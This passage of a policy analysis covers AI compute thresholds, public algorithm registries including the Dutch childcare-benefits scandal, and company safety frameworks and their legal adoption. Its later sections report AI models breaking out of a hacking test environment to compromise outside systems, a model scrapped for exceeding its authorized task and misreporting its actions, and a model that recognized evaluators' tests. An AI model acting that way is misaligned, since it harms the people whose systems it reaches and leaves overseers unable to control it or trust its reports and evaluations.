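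Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, typically with less than 1% of the original compute. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. This spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork, but a modification that uses little compute and has serious effects will usually not make anyone a provider.

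The second development is reasoning at run time. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and users can often improve the answer by paying for more computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, though an older model may be unable to use 100,000 times as much computation. Counting run-time computation toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, and a company could no longer calculate it before training. One possible fix is to keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one for some other systems.

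These changes make a fixed threshold too high for some purposes and too low for others. If a government wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, and the compute needed for that ability halves each year, a threshold of 10^25 should fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 after three years. If the government wants to cover only the most advanced models, and the compute used to train them grows fourfold each year, the rate Heim and Koessler report since 2010, the threshold should instead rise to 6.4 × 10^26, about 500 times the other figure. Regulators therefore need to decide what the threshold is for before they can tell whether to raise or lower it.

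### Proposals to update the thresholds

The European Commission has written that it may update the threshold so that it still singles out the most advanced models, which implies raising it. In 2023 only a handful of companies could train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 165 models will have passed that level by the end of 2028.

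In July 2025 the Commission did give reasons for a compute figure with a different purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, up from 10^22 in an earlier working paper. The Commission based the figure on estimates for eight existing models with very roughly a billion parameters. Oddly, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the line, while one with 600 million was above it because its developers had trained it on about 11 times as much text.

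For the higher threshold, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews and adjustments, and a requirement that companies notify the Commission when they commit computing resources to a training run. Another study in the same collection proposed identifying the most advanced models by their results on a range of benchmarks. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposed also considering how many people use a model, because a bias that does little harm in a rarely used model could do a lot of harm in a popular one.

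Lennart Heim defended compute thresholds in 2024 and was one of the researchers behind the 2025 proposal for updating them. Béland and Howlett would expect to find people like him looking after a policy instrument as circumstances change. But Heim and Koessler had acknowledged the measure's faults and recommended combining it with others, so his involvement in both is weak evidence that anyone was promoting thresholds for their own sake.

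Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. He wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act that year, but the consolidated text of July 27 still sets the threshold at 10^25. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on August 2 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

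Under the learning explanation, we would expect the Commission to have revised the threshold by now, since the Act allows it to and it has paid for research on how to do so. The delay may be justified, because companies need to know which rules will apply before they start an expensive training run. The garbage can model explains how the threshold was chosen better than it explains why the threshold hasn't changed, because leaving it in place requires no decision.

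The US federal government has moved from a published computing-power threshold to a judgment by officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in the order he revoked. But under the newer order, as published in the Federal Register, developers can ask the government whether a model in training is a covered frontier model. A test of hacking ability relates more directly to the danger than a count of operations does, but companies can no longer calculate for themselves whether a model is covered.

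## Public registries of AI systems and models

A compute threshold determines which developers must report their models to a government, and a registry holds the information they report. Governments have set up registries to win public trust, supervise a market and control what chatbots tell people. Some researchers want another kind, which would give governments warning of dangerous models.

### Eight entries in two cities

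In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public websites describing some of the algorithms they used. The cities had built these "AI registers" with Saidot, a Finnish company that sells software for managing AI, and announced them at an internet policy summit. Less than a month later, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers in an editorial. He hoped they would make AI seem as normal as any other public utility, and thought officials would behave better if they knew someone might be watching.

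In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) counted only five entries in Helsinki's registry, mostly chatbots, and three in Amsterdam's. Amsterdam's systems checked parked cars, sorted complaints about public spaces, and estimated how likely it was that someone was illegally renting out a home to tourists. Registration was voluntary, and neither city listed any systems that officials used in policing or welfare.

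Amsterdam's register also left out systems that other organizations ran in the city. It described the city's parking scanners but not commercial ones, and a crowd-monitoring experiment but not the police's facial recognition trials in the same places. During 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's main page without a clear explanation. One was for the crowd monitor, which was meant to check whether people were keeping 1.5 meters apart during the pandemic.

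Cath and Jansen used the term "ethics theater" for the praise of such limited measures, by analogy with security checks that make people feel safe while doing little to protect them. Their deeper objection was that a register takes the city's use of AI for granted, because officials describe a system only after they have decided to use it. They still called the registers a laudable first step, and the Amsterdam officials they spoke to already knew about the gaps. They were therefore criticizing what admirers expected of the registers more than the cities themselves. They also predicted that the most sensitive systems would probably remain missing from the registers.

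### The childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands already had a well-documented case of harm from such a system. Over many years, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded their benefits back, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it chose which applications its staff checked with a risk-scoring model that took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority found the administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

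This problem was fully defined. The harm was clear, investigators had traced how the model contributed to it, and the threshold for action was zero, since Dutch law forbids the government to discriminate at all. On this basis, the authority set five conditions in October 2024 for using software to select people for checks, which the Dutch interior ministry lists in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). An organization must look for discrimination before it uses the software and keep looking afterward. A human must make a real judgment before anything with legal effect happens, and the selection must not harm the selected person in other ways. If a decision follows, that person must be able to find out about the selection.

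The Dutch government opened its national Algorithm Register at the end of 2022, well after the problem arose. The people involved also overlap. In early 2025 Six Dijkstra, a member of parliament, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the register was still very sparsely filled. Pieter Omtzigt, who had helped to expose the scandal, founded Six Dijkstra's party, New Social Contract. This history seems to fit the ordinary account of policymaking much better than the garbage can model.

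The Algorithm Register's stated aim is to make the government's use of algorithms transparent and responsible by informing citizens, their representatives, the media and professionals. This is broader than preventing another scandal. Entries describe an algorithm's purpose, how it works and which assessments the organization has carried out.

The Algorithm Register held 1,450 descriptions on June 5, 2026, 40% more than in July 2025, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69 of them. About half of the descriptions were in the least consequential category, "other algorithms", while 653 were "impactful" and 41 were high-risk AI systems. Coverage was uneven. Eleven of the 12 provinces had published at least one description, but only two of the 25 regional health services had. The dashboard does not count readers, so it does not show whether the register is read by the citizens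 and journalists it is meant for.

In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority used the national algorithm register for its report *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). More than half of the municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of the registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment. The authority called for a legal duty to register. A regulator could at least ask about an empty assessment field, though it doesn't prove that nobody carried out an assessment.

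### Whether a register would have caught it

If the national register had existed in 2013, it could have helped only if the tax administration had voluntarily entered its risk model. It might have done so, since the Algorithm Register now lists several of its algorithms, including one that selects income tax returns. These entries are also evidence against Cath and Jansen's prediction, at least for a national register. But in another of the tax administration's entries, for software that handles provisional tax assessments, the impact assessment field was empty.

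The entry would also have had to mention nationality. The government has promised that central government bodies will register their risk-selection tools by the end of 2026, but a letter from the economic affairs ministry, *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), allows them to leave out selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. Officials who believed they were catching fraudsters could have used this exception to leave out nationality.

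Then someone would have had to connect the registry entry with what was happening to the families. A 2025 study for a network of public service organizations found that the organizations still did not tell people in their decisions when software had selected them for a check. A parent facing a demand for €30,000 would have had no reason to look up an algorithm. The study also found that the organizations did not yet routinely test for bias, and that they might not realize some of their tools were risk-selection tools, in which case they would not know to register them. The interior ministry acknowledges that the study was too limited to describe the whole government.

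Even a complete registry entry would not have covered much of the damage, because it happened after the model had run. Officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, a policy that no list of algorithms would have included and that the courts allowed for years.

So the register alone would probably not have exposed the scandal. It could have shortened the work of the journalists and members of parliament who eventually did, because they would have known that a model existed and could have demanded its criteria. A compulsory check for discrimination before the model went into use would have been a more direct remedy. Registration can't replace such checks, but it can help a regulator see whether organizations carry them out.

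### The EU database

The EU's database comes from product safety law, which already had a similar database for medical devices. Article 49 of the AI Act requires companies to register most high-risk systems before selling them or putting them into service. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for the database. The Act's stated reasons for registration are to make the work of the Commission and national authorities easier and to increase transparency toward the public.

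A company has to enter its name in the European database, along with the system's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities must also register their own use of high-risk systems, but entries on police, migration and border systems go into a section that only regulators can see. The public part of the database will therefore omit some of the uses that Cath and Jansen noticed were missing in Amsterdam.

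The AI Act treats software that helps authorities grant or reclaim public benefits as high-risk, so the European database might well have covered the Dutch tax administration's model. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that governments also award and recover benefits using simple decision rules without AI, which the database doesn't cover. The authority also thinks the database mainly covers the supply of products, whereas the Dutch register covers how organizations use them.

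Lawmakers postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems shortly before they were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the EU published the final law on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the law moved the deadline back 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It is therefore too early to judge the database by what it contains or who reads it.

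The same law reduced the information some companies must register. A company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is meant for one of the listed uses, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such companies to register. Lawmakers kept the requirement but asked for less information, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The change was meant to lower compliance costs, according to a European Parliament summary.

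These entries may prove the most useful in the database. A company that wrongly exempts itself avoids the other high-risk duties, and without an entry a regulator might never learn that the system exists. The entries at least let regulators look for implausible exemptions. That is a good reason to keep the requirement, if the shortened form still contains enough information to check.

### China's filings

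China's registry has the clearest purpose and the strongest consequences. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to file them with the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. They must file within ten working days of starting the service. A filing includes the type of algorithm, where the company uses it, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023 added a security assessment for chatbots and similar services open to the public.

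Technical guidance from February 2024 sets out how companies should test such a service. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

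By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process. The regulator publishes their names but little about how they work. For a chatbot, filing is in practice a license, because a company can't offer the service to the public without it.

China's government has therefore specified the test results that a service must achieve, which British ministers and the European Commission have not done. The harms on its list include discrimination and violations of privacy, so not all of it is censorship. But the list also includes political dissent, which shows that a government can clearly define a problem it should not try to solve.

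### A registry of frontier models

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose that governments require developers to register the most capable models with a public authority, whether or not they plan to release them. They also propose that developers document each system's size and purpose, how much computing it took, what risks they found and how they could shut it down. The public would see an edited version of the full documentation given to the authority.

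Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell found that China, the EU and South Korea required some form of model registration in February 2025, while Brazil, Britain and Canada did not. In the United States, Biden's Commerce Department had proposed regular reports on large models and computing clusters, but Trump revoked the order behind the proposal before the department adopted the proposal. The EU's scheme relies on the notifications that the compute threshold triggers, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk. This scheme is separate from the EU's database of high-risk systems.

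| | Main purpose | What goes in | Intended readers | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki | Public trust | Selected city systems | Residents | 8 in 2021 |
| Dutch national register | Transparency and responsible use | Purpose, working, assessments | Citizens, politicians, media, professionals | 1,450 in June 2026 |
| EU database | Market surveillance, transparency | Provider, purpose, data, status | Regulators, and the public for most uses | Main duties start in December 2027 |
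| China's filings | Control of content | Algorithm type, self-assessment, security tests | Internet regulator | 302 generative AI services by end of 2024 |
| Frontier model registry | Warning of dangerous models | Scale, uses, risks, safeguards | Government in full, public in part | Mostly still a proposal |

### One instrument for different problems

The same kind of measure has clearly served different problems. In the garbage can model, this would suggest that the solution came first and was then attached to problems. In Béland and Howlett's theory, it would suggest that an instrument constituency was promoting the measure. There is some evidence of promotion in the first case. Saidot stood to gain if more cities wanted registers, and the cities had a summit at which to announce theirs. But the cities almost certainly knew of the dangers. In February 2020 a Dutch court had stopped the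 government from using a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside the government could examine how it worked.

The evidence for a single constituency behind all the registries is weak. The EU adapted a tool from its product law, and China had required websites to file with the authorities long before it extended filing to algorithms. Governments register cars, companies, medicines and dogs for equally varied reasons. Problem surfing is not needed to explain this, because a list is an easy way to start supervising almost anything. To show that a constituency had spread AI registries, a researcher would have to find the same people recommending them in different places for different purposes.

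The different purposes also call for different registries. A resident who wants to challenge a decision needs to know that an algorithm played a part in it, preferably from the letter announcing the decision. A product inspector needs to know who made a system and where they sell it. Someone watching for dangerous models needs to hear about them before release, when companies have good reasons to keep the details from the public. A registry designed for all of these purposes may serve none of them well, and counting its entries won't reveal that.

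### Ignorance as a reason to act

The best argument for creating registries before defining a problem is that governments need them to find out what the problem is. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that the evidence available to governments is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on accidents that have never happened. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it.

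Companies may also have legal reasons not to write down risks. Casper and his co-authors cite published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side in a lawsuit. If the law doesn't require documents about risk, a cautious company may produce fewer of them. A government that waits for better evidence could then wait indefinitely, while the companies that benefit from the delay control most of the evidence.

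Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answer the worry about acting too soon by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules such as registration, evaluations and incident reports, because a mistaken process rule adds little more than paperwork.

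Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made the best-known case for evidence-based policy in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that AI policy "should be informed by scientific understanding", and that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They proposed that researchers and officials first classify the risks and study marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. Researchers and officials would then classify possible policies and draw up a blueprint matching responses to conditions.

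That position is reasonable, and the persistence of Biden's stopgap compute threshold supports it. Measures that governments adopt before they understand a problem can be hard to remove. The proposed blueprint would also include an agreement in advance about which findings should lead to which action. Most of the cases so far lack such an agreement.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them, and that people could use them to delay action forever. They also object that five of the 17 had industry affiliations the article did not disclose. Readers should know about those affiliations, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

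The two sides are close on registries. The 17 researchers also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, as their critics acknowledge in a footnote. The critics object that the researchers gave regulators no particular role in these. In July 2025, Bommasani and most of the other researchers argued in the journal Science that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much governments should compel and how soon.

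Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford center, took a more extreme position that does conflict with the Dutch experience. He dismissed action against AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem", saying there was no massive evidence of such discrimination. By then, a scandal with plentiful evidence of it had already brought down the Dutch government. That evidence had taken years to come out, partly because the tax administration controlled it.

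China's filings show a weakness in the distinction between regulating process and regulating substance. Formally, a company only submits documents and test results, but it can't open its chatbot to the public until it satisfies a regulator concerned with what the chatbot will say. A registration duty can therefore become a substantive limit without any change to its formal requirements. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell anticipate a similar objection and answer that any later restriction would depend on people acting on the evidence. That is a good answer where voters and courts can correct those people, but it is weaker elsewhere.

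### Readers, questions and review dates

A government that sets up a registry in order to learn should assign someone to read it, specify a question it could answer using the entries, and set a date on which officials will decide whether to change the registry or close it. Without these, officials could defend any registry, even one that nobody reads, by saying that it gathers evidence.

Amsterdam and Helsinki addressed their registers to all residents, which gave no particular group a reason to read them. The registers were experiments, and eight entries were enough to test a format but not to find out whether a city's algorithms treated people fairly.

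The Dutch national register began with an equally broad audience and has since come closer to meeting the standard. The data protection authority has used it to ask how many organizations assess the effects of their algorithms on people's rights. In 2025 the government asked its own auditors to examine the register's quality and completeness, according to a letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Ministers had hoped to fill the register by the end of 2025, but central government now has until the end of 2026 just to enter its risk-selection tools. The next review could more usefully examine whether anyone has used an entry to challenge a decision.

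The EU database has identified users, the national authorities that supervise the market, who need to know whether a product on sale complies with the law. The Act also requires periodic reviews. But lawmakers shortened the form before they had seen which information the authorities would use. Under the learning explanation, we would expect officials to collect entries for a few years and then drop the fields that nobody needed. Cost is a legitimate reason to simplify a form, but the decision was not based on evidence from the database.

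Someone reads China's filings closely to answer a precise question. The filings pass most of this test even though they serve a system of censorship, so the test can show only whether a registry can inform someone, not whether that person should have the information.

The proposals for frontier models specify who would read the registry but deliberately leave open what question it should answer. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell describe all their measures as "fully risk-agnostic", meaning they don't depend on any particular danger. This makes registration easier to agree on but harder to judge later. The British testers raise a more specific concern, which is how long companies use new models internally before anyone outside sees them. If developers had to register the date they first used each model internally and what they used it for, a government could find out within a year how long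 these periods are and whether they are growing.

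## Company safety frameworks and the danger levels they promise to set

A government could use a registry to learn which dangerous models exist, but for now the companies that build them mostly decide what to do about the danger. Many of these companies have published safety frameworks, in which they promise to add safeguards or stop if a model shows certain dangerous abilities in tests. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. The idea has since spread to British government guidance, an international summit and laws in California, New York and the European Union.

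### How a framework works

Anthropic's first policy was based on conditional, or "if-then", commitments (Anthropic, 2026). For example, if tests showed that a new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the company would need filters that block such help and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model before it could release it. If these safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would have to stop training more powerful models until they were.

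The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 was for the general-purpose models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

The first policy also defined the harm. A catastrophe meant devastation on the scale of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*). An AI model had to directly cause this devastation, which would not have happened without the model. The policy covered catastrophes caused by people misusing a model and by a model acting on its own. At least for ASL-3, the policy had all three parts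 of a defined problem from the start. None of the government measures described so far had all three when they began.

Kasirzadeh objected that nobody had justified the numbers, and asked why a catastrophe should begin at thousands of deaths rather than 10,000 or 100,000. The definition also left out harm from several models working together, and indirect harm, such as a conflict that an AI arms race helped cause.

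### From a company policy to a summit promise

The British government took up the idea within weeks. It asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and on October 27, 2023, it released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine practices those policies might include. The first was "responsible capability scaling", a name very close to that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company would decide in advance how much risk to accept, commit to safeguards at each level of risk, and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

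British officials said these levels should depend on observations so specific that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. But they thought the science of testing was too young for any fixed list of observations to catch every risk. They expected companies to keep refining their levels, though they made none of this compulsory.

In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks if they had not already done so. According to the UK government, each company would state the level at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. In the most extreme cases, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. They were to publish the levels before the Paris summit of February 2025, so most of them had promised to stop at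 a level they had not yet set.

At least ten of the 16 signatories later published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names as signatories, are not among those ten. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or as the summit opened. The summit's date evidently prompted them, as the garbage can model would suggest, although any promise with a deadline might have had the same effect. The companies still did better than the governments at Seoul, which promised shared thresholds but never produced them.

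A danger level can be exact without being sensible. In August 2025 xAI wrote that it would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on a public test of honesty. Anyone can check whether a model meets that level, but it's hard to see why one that is dishonest 49% of the time would be acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks are the oldest, mostly describe their levels in words.

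### Help with biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The table compares them with similar levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Level | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
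| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | All available evidence, with no fixed pass mark | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its existing ones |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Taking the place of a rare specialist on a well-funded team whose weapon could have consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | All available evidence, with no fixed pass mark | Existing protections extended to more uses, and policy advice on the likeliest threats |
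| OpenAI, "High" level | Meaningful help to people with basic training in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Evaluations, which an internal advisory group interprets | Safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Early warning tests, then a closer assessment | A reasoned case, before wide release, that the risk is acceptable |

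Parts of these definitions can be measured. Anthropic compares its second level with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and specifies that the rare specialists number in the hundreds. Researchers could also test the first level by giving a model to one group of volunteers but not another, then comparing how far each group gets with harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty.

But the result would still need interpreting. If the model raised the volunteers' success rate from 2% to 4%, one person could call that a doubling and another an increase of two people in a hundred. The interpretation would depend on what "significant", "meaningful" and "severe" mean, and none of the three companies attaches a number to these words.

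Anthropic ran into this difficulty. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue from those tests that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, because knowing about a weapon doesn't mean being able to build one. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

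A company can still act in that zone by assuming the worst. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and found the burden reasonable. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger came mainly from many users getting around the filters, and much less from employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a requirement or lowering one it was about to miss.

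### The promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its best-known commitment, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, American politics had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards that the higher levels would need. For example, the research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

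The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic is clearly ahead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. A delay would probably be most expensive when several companies are level and one of them is careless. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait in that case, though the company writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

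Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but the company could have made it just as well in September 2023, when it made the promise. Since then, the higher levels had come closer, and keeping the promise had become more likely to require a sacrifice. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

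The framework therefore remained in place while its purpose changed greatly. The first version was supposed to make the company stop under certain conditions, while the new one mainly requires it to explain itself, in risk reports every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". The company power explanation fits this well, since Anthropic wrote the promise, interpreted it and withdrew it without needing anyone's permission. But the reports also gave outsiders more to criticize, and one outsider did so within months.

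### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic's policy also sets a level for models that automate AI research. A model reaches it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the level as reached if AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

This kind of progress multiplies. If developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined annual gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the annual gain becomes 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

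Anthropic revised this definition twice within five months. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, which could double without progress becoming twice as fast. In July it excluded cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. The company admitted that the level had "proven difficult to operationalize".

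METR, which had seen extensive private data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A day later, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had not worked on the review, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress had already reached that level.

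*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave different answers about the threshold on consecutive days. In its November 9 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. Still, the threshold's definition does not meet the 2023 British standard, under which people with the same information should reach the same answer.

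On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. The pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The promise was evidently not necessary for a pause, but without it nobody outside the company can predict when the next one will happen.

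### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had a similar test of its framework in the summer of 2026. During internal hacking evaluations, its models broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new model, Astra, was nearing the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models added about 20% to its computing needs.

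On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the highest danger level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That is close to the definition OpenAI had published in April 2025. The company therefore doesn't seem to have changed the definition to keep Astra below that level, as one might suspect when a company rewrites its rules just as a model approaches it. OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger safeguards.

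On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized task, and the other tested how it reported its actions.

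In the garbage can model's terms, this is the best candidate so far for a decision by resolution. Staff identified a problem and brought it to the release decision, where it determined the outcome. But resolution strictly means solving the problem, and scrapping a model protects its would-be users without giving the company a way to build one that stays within its instructions. Better scores from later models on the same two evaluations would be evidence that OpenAI had found a way, though they would need careful interpretation because the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, usually recognized the British institute's tests.

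It's less clear that the framework deserves the credit. The reported results compare the model with its predecessor and not with a fixed level of danger, so they don't show whether it was safe enough to release. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The company had launched three other models that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It did give something up, however, since people expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help.

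In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

### Frameworks in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, mandatory for developers that exceed the law's computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days.

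The law also defines the problem. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
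- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 thus defines the harm and how AI would cause it more precisely than the British or European rules do, but legislators wrote this definition two years after the first framework. They also left each developer to complete the definition by deciding which abilities would create such a risk, how to test for them and what to do if it finds them. A company breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but it can legally write one that requires little.

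Lawmakers appear to have added a definition of catastrophe to an existing measure, the safety framework. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California set it at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. The financial figures would probably not differ a hundredfold if people had worked out the harm first and then designed frameworks to prevent it. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, as speed limits are, but a court can apply it.

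For its own decisions, Anthropic uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" instead of California's definition. A footnote to its policy explains this, gives existential threats as an example, and says the company meets the state's requirements in a separate document. Anthropic therefore dropped the numbers from its own definition of catastrophe while California was adding numbers to the legal one.

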